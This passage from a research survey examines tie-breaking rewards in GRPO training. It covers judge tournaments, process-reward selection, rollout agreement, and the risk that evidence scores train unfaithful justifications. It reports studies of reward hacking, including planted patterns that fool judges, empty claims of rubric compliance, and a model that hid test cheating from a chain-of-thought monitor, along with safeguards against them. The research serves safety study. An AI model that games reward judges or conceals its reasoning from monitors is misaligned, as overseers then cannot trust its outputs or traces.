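| Full tournament for tied groups | 53.5 | 12.5 | 459 |
| Cheaper tournament for tied groups | 53.9 | 7.7 | 455 |

This is good evidence that a model can learn from tied groups. The outcome-only run replaced tied groups with mixed ones, so it didn't train on fewer rollouts. The tournament that used less compute did better with half as many generated rollouts, even though the judge supplied the rewards in 43% of its groups. Scoring traces separately in tied groups accounts for 5.0 of the 7.6 points gained, so most of the benefit came from rewarding those groups at all, and a smaller part from comparing traces in pairs.

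Using the tournament on every group did worse than using it only for ties, but in that run the judge replaced the correctness reward. Deng and colleagues added their quality score to the success reward and got the full benefit only when they applied it to every group. The two results are compatible because a secondary score may help in mixed groups as long as correctness still counts.

Time per update fell by 27% with the reduced tournament and 41% with the full one. These figures leave out the hardware for the judge, which has 685 billion parameters and receives the reference answer. Training with either of two smaller judges also produced better models than training with the outcome reward, but the smallest judge had 122 billion parameters, about fifteen times as many as the model being trained. Some of the gain may come from the judge's own mathematical knowledge, so a judge no stronger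 than the model might help much less.

The results also combine ties among correct answers with ties among wrong ones, which were more common early in training. Ranking wrong answers can reinforce bad arguments. In another published example, the correct answer is 27, one response guesses 41, and the other extrapolates a false pattern to reach 20. The judge prefers the second, partly because 20 is closer to 27. Zhou and colleagues report that the tournament's lead grew late in training, when all-correct groups were more common. This is consistent with a benefit from ranking correct answers, but the outcome-only run often stalled or declined in the same period, which could also explain the growing lead.

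The researchers measured only whether answers improved, so it is unknown whether the trained model's reasoning became sounder. The judge also read only the solution in the model's response, because two full reasoning traces together could exceed 160,000 tokens.

### Selecting correct rollouts instead of rewarding them

A trainer can use reasoning scores to choose which rollouts to learn from, without changing the rewards. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Correctness: Harmonizing Process and Outcome Rewards through RL Training*, a different paper from the *Beyond Correctness* that introduced VERITAS. Their method, PROF, samples eight rollouts and keeps four, balancing right and wrong answers as evenly as possible. A process reward model grades every step, and PROF keeps the correct rollouts with the highest average grades. One variant picks the wrong rollouts at random, and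 the other keeps those with the lowest grades.

The rollouts that PROF keeps get ordinary outcome rewards, so an all-correct group remains tied. PROF can improve the reasoning only through mixed groups, where it changes which correct rollouts the model learns from. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Grades added to the reward | PROF, random wrong answers | PROF, lowest-graded wrong answers |
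|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the grades directly to the reward gave worse results than plain GRPO on every model. With the larger Qwen model, responses grew long and repetitive, which raised the average grade without improving the solutions. PROF uses the grades only to select rollouts, which gives the model less to exploit, since a high grade can keep a correct rollout from being removed but can't increase its reward. PROF sampled twice as many rollouts as GRPO in these runs, but it still outperformed GRPO on the larger Qwen model when the two were compared at equal estimated compute.

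The filter is only moderately accurate. Claude, acting as a judge, found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of the correct answers from the untrained seven-billion-parameter model. Discarding the lower-graded half of the correct answers removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% if half were discarded at random. That left flawed reasoning in about 18% of the remaining correct answers. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of correct test answers with PROF and 8% with GRPO.

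Ye and colleagues made the selection stricter by raising the number of rollouts sampled per question from 4 to 16 while still keeping only four. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, as one would expect if a stricter filter selects more traces that the process reward model overrates. With the variant that grades only correct answers, accuracy started falling later, after 12 rollouts.

### Ties broken by agreement or rivalry

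Some rewards separate equally correct rollouts without assessing their evidence. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ROAR, which rewards a correct rollout for resembling the others in its group. ROAR weights similarity in meaning and overlap in wording equally, then averages the result over the other rollouts. It needs no judge and adds almost no training time.

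Among traces that reach the correct answer, unusual ones are somewhat more likely to contain flawed reasoning. For 126 problems, annotators compared the most and least typical of these traces without knowing which was which. They found unresolved errors or inadequate support in 22% of the most typical traces and 35% of the least typical.

The headline accuracy gain is much less certain. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 55.5% with ROAR and 49.5% with GRPO. This 6-point gain came from the seed on which plain GRPO did worst, and the other two seeds gave differences of +0.1 and −0.9 points. The average gain over the three seeds was 1.7 points for this model and 1.4 points for a four-billion-parameter model.

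In a blind check of 100 problems that all the compared models had answered correctly, 18% of ROAR's traces were flawed, compared with 32% of GRPO's. A language model applying the same guidelines found a smaller difference, with flaws in 35% of ROAR's traces and 42% of GRPO's. The check covers one trained model per method, so it can't show whether the improvement would hold with a different seed.

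Rewarding agreement can also reinforce a shared mistake. In one problem, the task is to find the price of barley in a country that opens to trade. Demand is three bushels and supply is one, so the country must import two. Two traces give the correct price, but the one with the higher agreement score describes the two bushels as exports, while the lower-scoring one correctly describes them as imports. In the annual-report example, if most rollouts cited record sales, ROAR would give the lowest bonus to the one that quoted the income table.

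*Agon* (Beliaev, 2026) makes two versions of a 600-million-parameter model compete. They take turns, with one drafting solutions and the other reading a summary of a draft, without its final answer, before solving the problem. A correct answer earns 2 points, plus 1 more if the draft was wrong. On 300 hard problems, the pair reached 61% accuracy, compared with 30% for GRPO. Much of this gain comes from the setup, since the pair reached 46% without the bonus and GRPO reached 35% when it also got a second pass at each problem. Each figure comes from one training run, and Beliaev used the test problems to choose which model went first.

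The bonus doesn't depend on the reasoning trace, although it is meant to grade reasoning implicitly. If all eight second-stage answers are correct, those that followed a wrong draft earn 3 and the rest earn 2. If the drafts were all correct too, the group stays tied and drops out of training. Beliaev acknowledges that the bonus may work simply by giving more weight to correct answers in harder situations.

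Agon has an optional extra reward that breaks ties by length, giving half a point to a correct answer that is shorter than an equally correct draft. With this reward, the average final response fell from 3,500 to 2,600 tokens, and accuracy barely changed, from 61% to 60%. A tie-breaker can thus change a model's behavior considerably without improving its accuracy.

### The missing random control

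None of the experiments with Groupwise Ranking Reward, Reasoning Arena, ROAR or Agon includes a run that breaks ties at random. The closest control is in PROF, where random selection scored only slightly above plain GRPO. That suggests the process grades mattered, but PROF leaves all-correct groups tied. Gwak and Ritter tested random bonuses that do break such ties, and on one of their benchmarks these bonuses produced the whole gain.

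The gap matters most for Reasoning Arena. Random rankings favor no particular kind of reasoning, so they probably don't explain a gain of 7.6 points. They could still slow the outcome reward's influence by filling nearly half of each batch with noise, which might help because the outcome-only run often got worse after its early progress. A trainer could test this by shuffling the tournament rewards within each tied group, using the control that Gwak and Ritter describe.

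## Can a model learn to write convincing justifications instead?

When every rollout in a group is correct, the evidence score alone determines which rollouts become more likely. Training then reinforces anything that raises the score, even if it played no part in reaching the answer. Suppose eight rollouts all give 2019 as the company's first profitable year, and a judge scores the evidence in seven of them at 0.6. The eighth has the same evidence but ends with "every claim above comes directly from the report", and the judge gives it 0.7. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so the model becomes more likely to add that sentence.

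In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace the general problem to rewards that compress many qualities into one number. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can then earn the same score, and training gradually shifts the model towards whichever is easier to produce.

### Four changes that raise the same score

A rising evidence score can reflect at least four changes in a model. A trainer can tell some of them apart by editing the annual report so that the first profit falls in 2018, then checking whether the model's answer changes to match.

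| Change in the model | Example | Does the answer follow the edited report? |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of evidence | It reads the income table instead of relying on memory | Not before training, but afterwards |
| Better reporting of evidence used | It always read the table, and now quotes it instead of record sales | Before and after |
| Invented support | It still relies on memory, but now cites evidence | Neither before nor after |
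| Text aimed at the judge | It adds that the report fully supports the answer | Same as before training |

Invented support can consist of real facts, as it did for the famous company whose first profitable year the model already knew.

An evidence score can penalize honesty. The statement "I recall that this company first made a profit in 2019" may accurately describe how the model got its answer, but it fails a source check because it cites nothing in the report. A rollout that also relied on memory but quotes the income table passes. If a tied group contains both, the update makes the accurate account less likely.

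Models wrote misleading explanations before anyone rewarded them for evidence-consistent reasoning. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that explanations omit features of the prompt that influenced the answer, and Lanham and colleagues found that models don't reliably use their written reasoning to decide. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models can exploit a flaw in the reward without mentioning it. Outcome rewards alone can also encourage rationalization. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), models received instructions at test time that conflicted with what training had rewarded. As training went on, their reasoning traces increasingly argued for a conclusion they already favored.

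### Which trick a model learns first

A judge can have many weaknesses that a model never exploits, because training only reinforces text that the model produces. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which weakness a model will exploit first from what they call exposure, the share of responses that contain a certain pattern multiplied by the probability that the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 responses per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three undeserved rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.5% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about one.

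The experimenters trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict on the answer as the only reward. Some judges accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The model almost never wrote these on its own, so the experimenters first added 14 such patterns to its fine-tuning data at different rates. Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that most often fooled the judge came first in only six.

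All 12 runs used hard problems. On these problems, an exploit was often the only response in its group to earn a reward, so its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. For a yes-or-no evidence check, a problem is hard in this sense when honest traces rarely pass. In a group of eight rollouts, a trick that passes gets an advantage of +2.65 if the other seven fail, and zero if they all pass, because the group then ties. A check that rejects sound paraphrases therefore gives a larger advantage to traces that trick it.

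These judges graded answers rather than evidence, and the experimenters had to plant the patterns. The results therefore don't show how quickly a model would exploit an evidence score. But phrases such as "as the report clearly shows" are common in ordinary model writing, so they may appear without being planted.

### Claims of compliance in place of content

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, saw a model replace content with claims about content. They trained models to answer open-ended science questions, each with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain. A 32-billion-parameter judge decided which criteria a response met, and the weighted total was the reward.

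Before reinforcement learning, one version of the model learned to imitate answers from a larger model that was given the rubric and told to maximize the score. Another version wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Both then trained on the rubric reward with GRPO, using eight responses per question.

After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first version's responses for mentioning the rubric or praising their own correctness, length or structure. One task was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The first version's response claimed to present the derivation, to be "at least 7000 words long" and to meet the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. A response from the second version wrote out formulas and got 0.648. If these two responses had made up a group, GRPO would have given the one with empty claims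 an advantage of +1 and the one with formulas −1.

The experimenters then told the same judge to regrade the flagged responses, quoting supporting text and giving no credit for claims of compliance alone.

| Training before the rubric reward | Flagged | Original score | After regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the larger model's answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Matching its next-token probabilities | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

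The new instructions caused nearly all of the drop in the first version's score. Checking the quotations as well lowered it only from 0.422 to 0.404. The judge could evidently recognize many of the empty claims when instructed to look for them.

Ties also returned. In 41.2% of the first version's groups at step 600, all eight responses had full marks, so the rubric reward could no longer separate them. Responses with perfect scores still differed greatly in quality, just as responses with correct answers did. Any remaining signal in those groups could come only from other terms, such as a length penalty.

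The two versions probably differ less than the regraded scores suggest, because few of the second version's responses were graded more strictly. When GPT-4o-mini applied similar rules to every response on held-out questions, the two versions scored 0.682 and 0.735 with a 3-billion-parameter model, and 0.815 and 0.829 with a 7-billion-parameter one. That comparison used a different judge and different questions, so it doesn't contradict the fall to 0.404, but it makes the overall damage harder to estimate.

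Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's answers contained claims of compliance alongside real content, and that reinforcement learning then favored the claims. When they removed the instruction to maximize the score, the model learned a different trick, writing outlines of answers with directions such as "Provide a quantitative example". One outline earned 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a search for such directions flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The search can also catch legitimate advice, so not every flagged response was an exploit.

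An evidence judge that credits "the income table confirms this" without looking for the figures would have the same weakness.

### More decisive arguments, no better judgment

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether rewarding good arguments leads to good judgments. They took 156 moral dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic solver to confirm that, as encoded, no action could satisfy both competing duties. A small Gemma model wrote arguments about each dilemma from five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism. The dilemmas had no correct answer to reward, so the training signal came from the quality of the argument, as it comes from an evidence score when every answer in a group is correct.

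For each prompt, the model wrote eight responses and then judged every pair of them in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The program converted the results into strengths, subtracted a length penalty and updated the model.

The judge was reasonable at the start. On pairs of arguments written by people, it agreed with the human preference 78.5% of the time when it chose the same argument in both orders. But in training, it partly rewarded style. Words such as "must" and "should" were the most strongly linked to reward of all the features that changed consistently, and their frequency rose by about one standard deviation between the first and second pass through the dilemmas.

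The trained model was then tested on other moral questions.

| Behavior | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party narrates | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, but it was no less likely to side with the narrator and slightly more willing to accept the user's premises. Scores from a larger judge not used in training showed the same direction of change in framing. The drop on fables is small, but its 95% interval of 1.5 to 4.8 points excludes zero. Each configuration was trained only once, although the same split between consistency and judgment appeared in all three.

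Consistency in one role didn't carry over to another, either. When the trained model judged human arguments, it left 47.3% of pairs unresolved, up from 33.5% before training. A trainer who measured only whether verdicts on moral questions stayed the same when the order changed would have seen clear progress.

### Reasoning towards a known answer

A model that settles on 2019 before writing its trace is in much the same position as one that is given the answer and asked for the reasoning. The second case is common when developers have good answers but no reasoning to train on. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, using three measures of how much a known answer shapes a trace.

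The simplest score counts distinctive words that the trace shares with the answer but not with the question. The next measures how much the answer guides the writing. For question $Q$, answer $A$ and a trace of $T$ tokens $r_1, \dots, r_T$, it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[H(r_t \mid Q, r_{<t}) - H(r_t \mid Q, A, r_{<t})\big],$$

where $H$ is the model's uncertainty about the next token. If seeing the answer makes each next token much easier to predict, the score is high.

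The last score measures how much of the answer a model can recover from the finished trace. It uses MAVEN's formula for valuing a set of evidence, but replaces the evidence with the trace and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Gao and Marttinen reward a high score, while Peng and colleagues treat an unusually high one as a sign that the trace encodes the answer. Both interpretations can be right. MAVEN applies the formula mainly to passages from a source, but a model can write anything in a trace, including a disguised copy of the answer.

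The table shows each score rescaled against reference traces, and lower scores are better. The last column gives the share of traces that score low on both guidance and recovery. These traces resemble ones written without the answer.

| Instruction to the model | Shared words | Guidance while writing | Answer recoverable | Resembles unaided reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% |
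| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% |
| Write an abstract plan first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8% |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the visible overlap but made the writing depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. If an evidence score penalizes traces for stating their conclusion too early, the model may similarly learn to delay the conclusion without reasoning any differently.

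Training on rationalized traces may also damage reasoning. An eight-billion-parameter model solved 70.0% of the AIME 2025 competition problems before training and 33.3% after training on traces written with the answer in view. When the traces came from a refined version of the planning method, it solved 44.2%. Peng and colleagues note that the training questions contained little comparable mathematics, and much of the loss occurred even with the better traces, so rationalization explains only part of it.

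### Should training reward the trace at all?

One side of this dispute argues that developers should deliberately train models to write informative traces. Outcome rewards shape a trace only to help produce a good answer, so the trace may omit whatever a reader would need. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward each trace for making its own output more predictable than the other traces for the same prompt do. With prompt $x$, trace $z_i$, output $o_i$ of $|o_i|$ tokens and $n$ rollouts, the reward is

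$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log P(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right].$$

This reward can break a tie among correct answers. Suppose four rollouts answer 2019, treated here as a single token, and their traces give that answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50. The average is 0.84, so the first three rollouts earn about +0.13 and the last about −0.52. But a trace that only restates the answer can also reach 0.95, because the formula includes no check against the annual report.

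A model could raise this reward by inventing a private code in its traces. To discourage that, the method penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace. It also caps the highest rewards, so training concentrates on the least informative traces.

One experiment began with a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor reading its traces. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer traces instead produced traces of nearly the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. When the new training left out the penalty for changed meanings, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating, but its false alarm rate rose to 20.1%.

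In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) reward accurate reporting more directly. They insert a word or phrase into a question and see whether the model's decision changes. For example, a question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the explanation should mention the word. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the decision or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

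The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a type of question not used in training. The experimenters checked whether the models had gamed the reward by shortening explanations or copying the prompt, and concluded that neither explained the gain. But the skill transferred poorly between random insertions and phrases stating a user's opinion, so the models had learned to report only certain influences.

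Opponents argue that a trace is a useful record only while nobody rewards its appearance. A model rewarded more for traces without signs of cheating may keep cheating but stop writing about it. This is how Anwar and colleagues produced the model that hid its cheating. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a related finding by Chua and Evans. Every model trained with rewards on the whole response, including the trace, favored unfaithful responses over faithful ones for every cue tested. Models trained only on outcomes did better, although the test measured only whether a trace mentioned a planted cue.

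Accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic provide some evidence about the effects of weaker pressure on reasoning traces. In some training runs for recent OpenAI models, graders had access to the traces. OpenAI found no clear damage to monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with its analysis. Anthropic exposed the traces of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that this significantly lowers confidence in the traces as a record of the model's intentions. An evidence score in tied groups would apply more pressure than these accidents did, because it would be the only thing separating the rollouts.

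Much of the disagreement depends on what a reward penalizes. Anwar and colleagues' reward favors a trace that reveals the output, even when the output is bad, while a monitor's penalty favors one that conceals it. Evidence scores do some of both, because they favor specific, checkable statements but penalize an admission that the model guessed. Cheah and colleagues object similarly to MARIO, an earlier method that rewarded explanations for helping another model reach the right label. They argue that it trains a model to write persuasive justifications, which may hide the model's own biases.

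### Scoring the explanation but not the private trace

A compromise is to have the model write a private trace, an answer and a separate explanation for the reader, and to score only the explanation for evidence. The trainer applies the evidence advantage to the explanation's tokens but not to the trace's. In an all-correct group, the trace's tokens then have zero advantage, so the tie-breaker changes the trace only indirectly.

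The indirect effects can be large because the same parameters produce both texts. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used this kind of masking in their main experiment, applying the reward's update only to the visible argument. The private trace still shrank from 392 to 265 words, while the visible answer grew from 780 to 1,078. Their overlap in wording fell by 35%, whereas it rose by 4% when the update included the trace. The lower overlap gives a reader less reason to treat the visible answer as a summary of the trace, though it doesn't prove that the explanation became less faithful.

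Including the trace in the update wasn't clearly better. The model trained that way scored 2.1 points higher on the fables, but it accepted the user's framing 5.8 points more often and sided with the narrator 3.7 points more often.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that rewards for visible text can also affect a private trace. First, a model that learns to make its output look safe may generalize this to its trace. Second, the output depends on the trace, so a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking output more likely, and ordinary training then reinforces both. Excluding the trace's tokens from the update should block the second effect but not the first.

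The compromise also has a weaker goal. An explanation written after the answer can report the evidence accurately, but scoring it does little to make the model use that evidence to reach the answer.

### Which safeguards have experiments tested?

Before training begins, trainers can look for weaknesses by sampling the model's traces, finding common phrases that add no evidence, and measuring how often each one raises the judge's score. This applies the audit by Lyu and colleagues to evidence. Their results also show the limits of fixing weaknesses one at a time. In each of four further runs, they blocked one pattern by rule and the model exploited another. Exposure correctly predicted the replacement in three of the four.

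The best-tested safeguard during training is a different judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models against one judge and evaluated them with a panel of three stronger judges from different companies. At each checkpoint, they calculated the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge that all three panel judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

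About a third of the wrongly credited criteria involved content that the response never stated but the judge inferred or treated as present. An evidence judge that fills gaps this way would reward a model for leaving steps out.

A second judge can't detect flaws that the criteria omit. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%. Training had made responses more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Similarly, a second judge that can't see the image would not detect an invented observation.

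A held-out judge can also share the training judge's weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes experiments in which training against judges that reasoned before scoring produced text that fooled the held-out judge too. The trained model reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. The same review reports that an auditing agent without access to the judge flagged all six runs in which exploitation had occurred, but this doesn't show how often the agent would flag a run without exploitation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a testbed that plants known biases in a judge, which offers a controlled way to find out.

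Measures that trainers never use as rewards are more informative when they test a different kind of thing from the reward. The fables did this for moral arguments, since they have reference answers and need no judge. For evidence scores, an obvious candidate is to edit the source and check whether the answer changes to match. This would have caught the model that cites the income table but answers from memory. Experiments by Cheah and colleagues suggest that the held-out edits should differ from any used in training, because a model can learn to acknowledge one kind of edit without acknowledging others. Yu and colleagues took a similar precaution by scoring their traces on a stricter sufficiency measure than the one they had rewarded.

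Passing such a test doesn't guarantee a readable explanation. In one case, a reward for dependence on the image shortened traces to an average of 3.6 tokens, even though the answers might well have changed with the picture.

Human readers can catch exploits that nobody thought to measure. If 5% of high-scoring traces contain an obvious exploit, a random sample of 60 will include at least one about 95% of the time. But readers who see only the trace can be persuaded as easily as a judge, so they need the source as well. Human audit is largely untested as a safeguard here. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with expert graders, but neither they nor Wang and colleagues used human readers to decide when to stop training. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not have people evaluate the trained model's arguments.

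Trainers usually decide when to stop by comparing two curves. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same responses with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A fixed bias in either judge shifts its curve by a constant, so the warning sign is a widening gap. For an evidence score, a trainer could stop when the score keeps rising but the share of answers that change to match an edited source does not.

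Mahmoud and colleagues' results show that stopping training early could preserve more of a model's improvement. Under the weak judge, the medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward didn't reflect this decline and was still at or near its highest point at the end of training.

They also found a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in view, and the program measures how much less likely the same model would be to write them without it. This gap narrows as the model learns what the rubric asks for. The signal's best point came within 100 steps of the panel's in all four main runs, but the researchers located these peaks after training and did not test a rule for stopping a run in progress.
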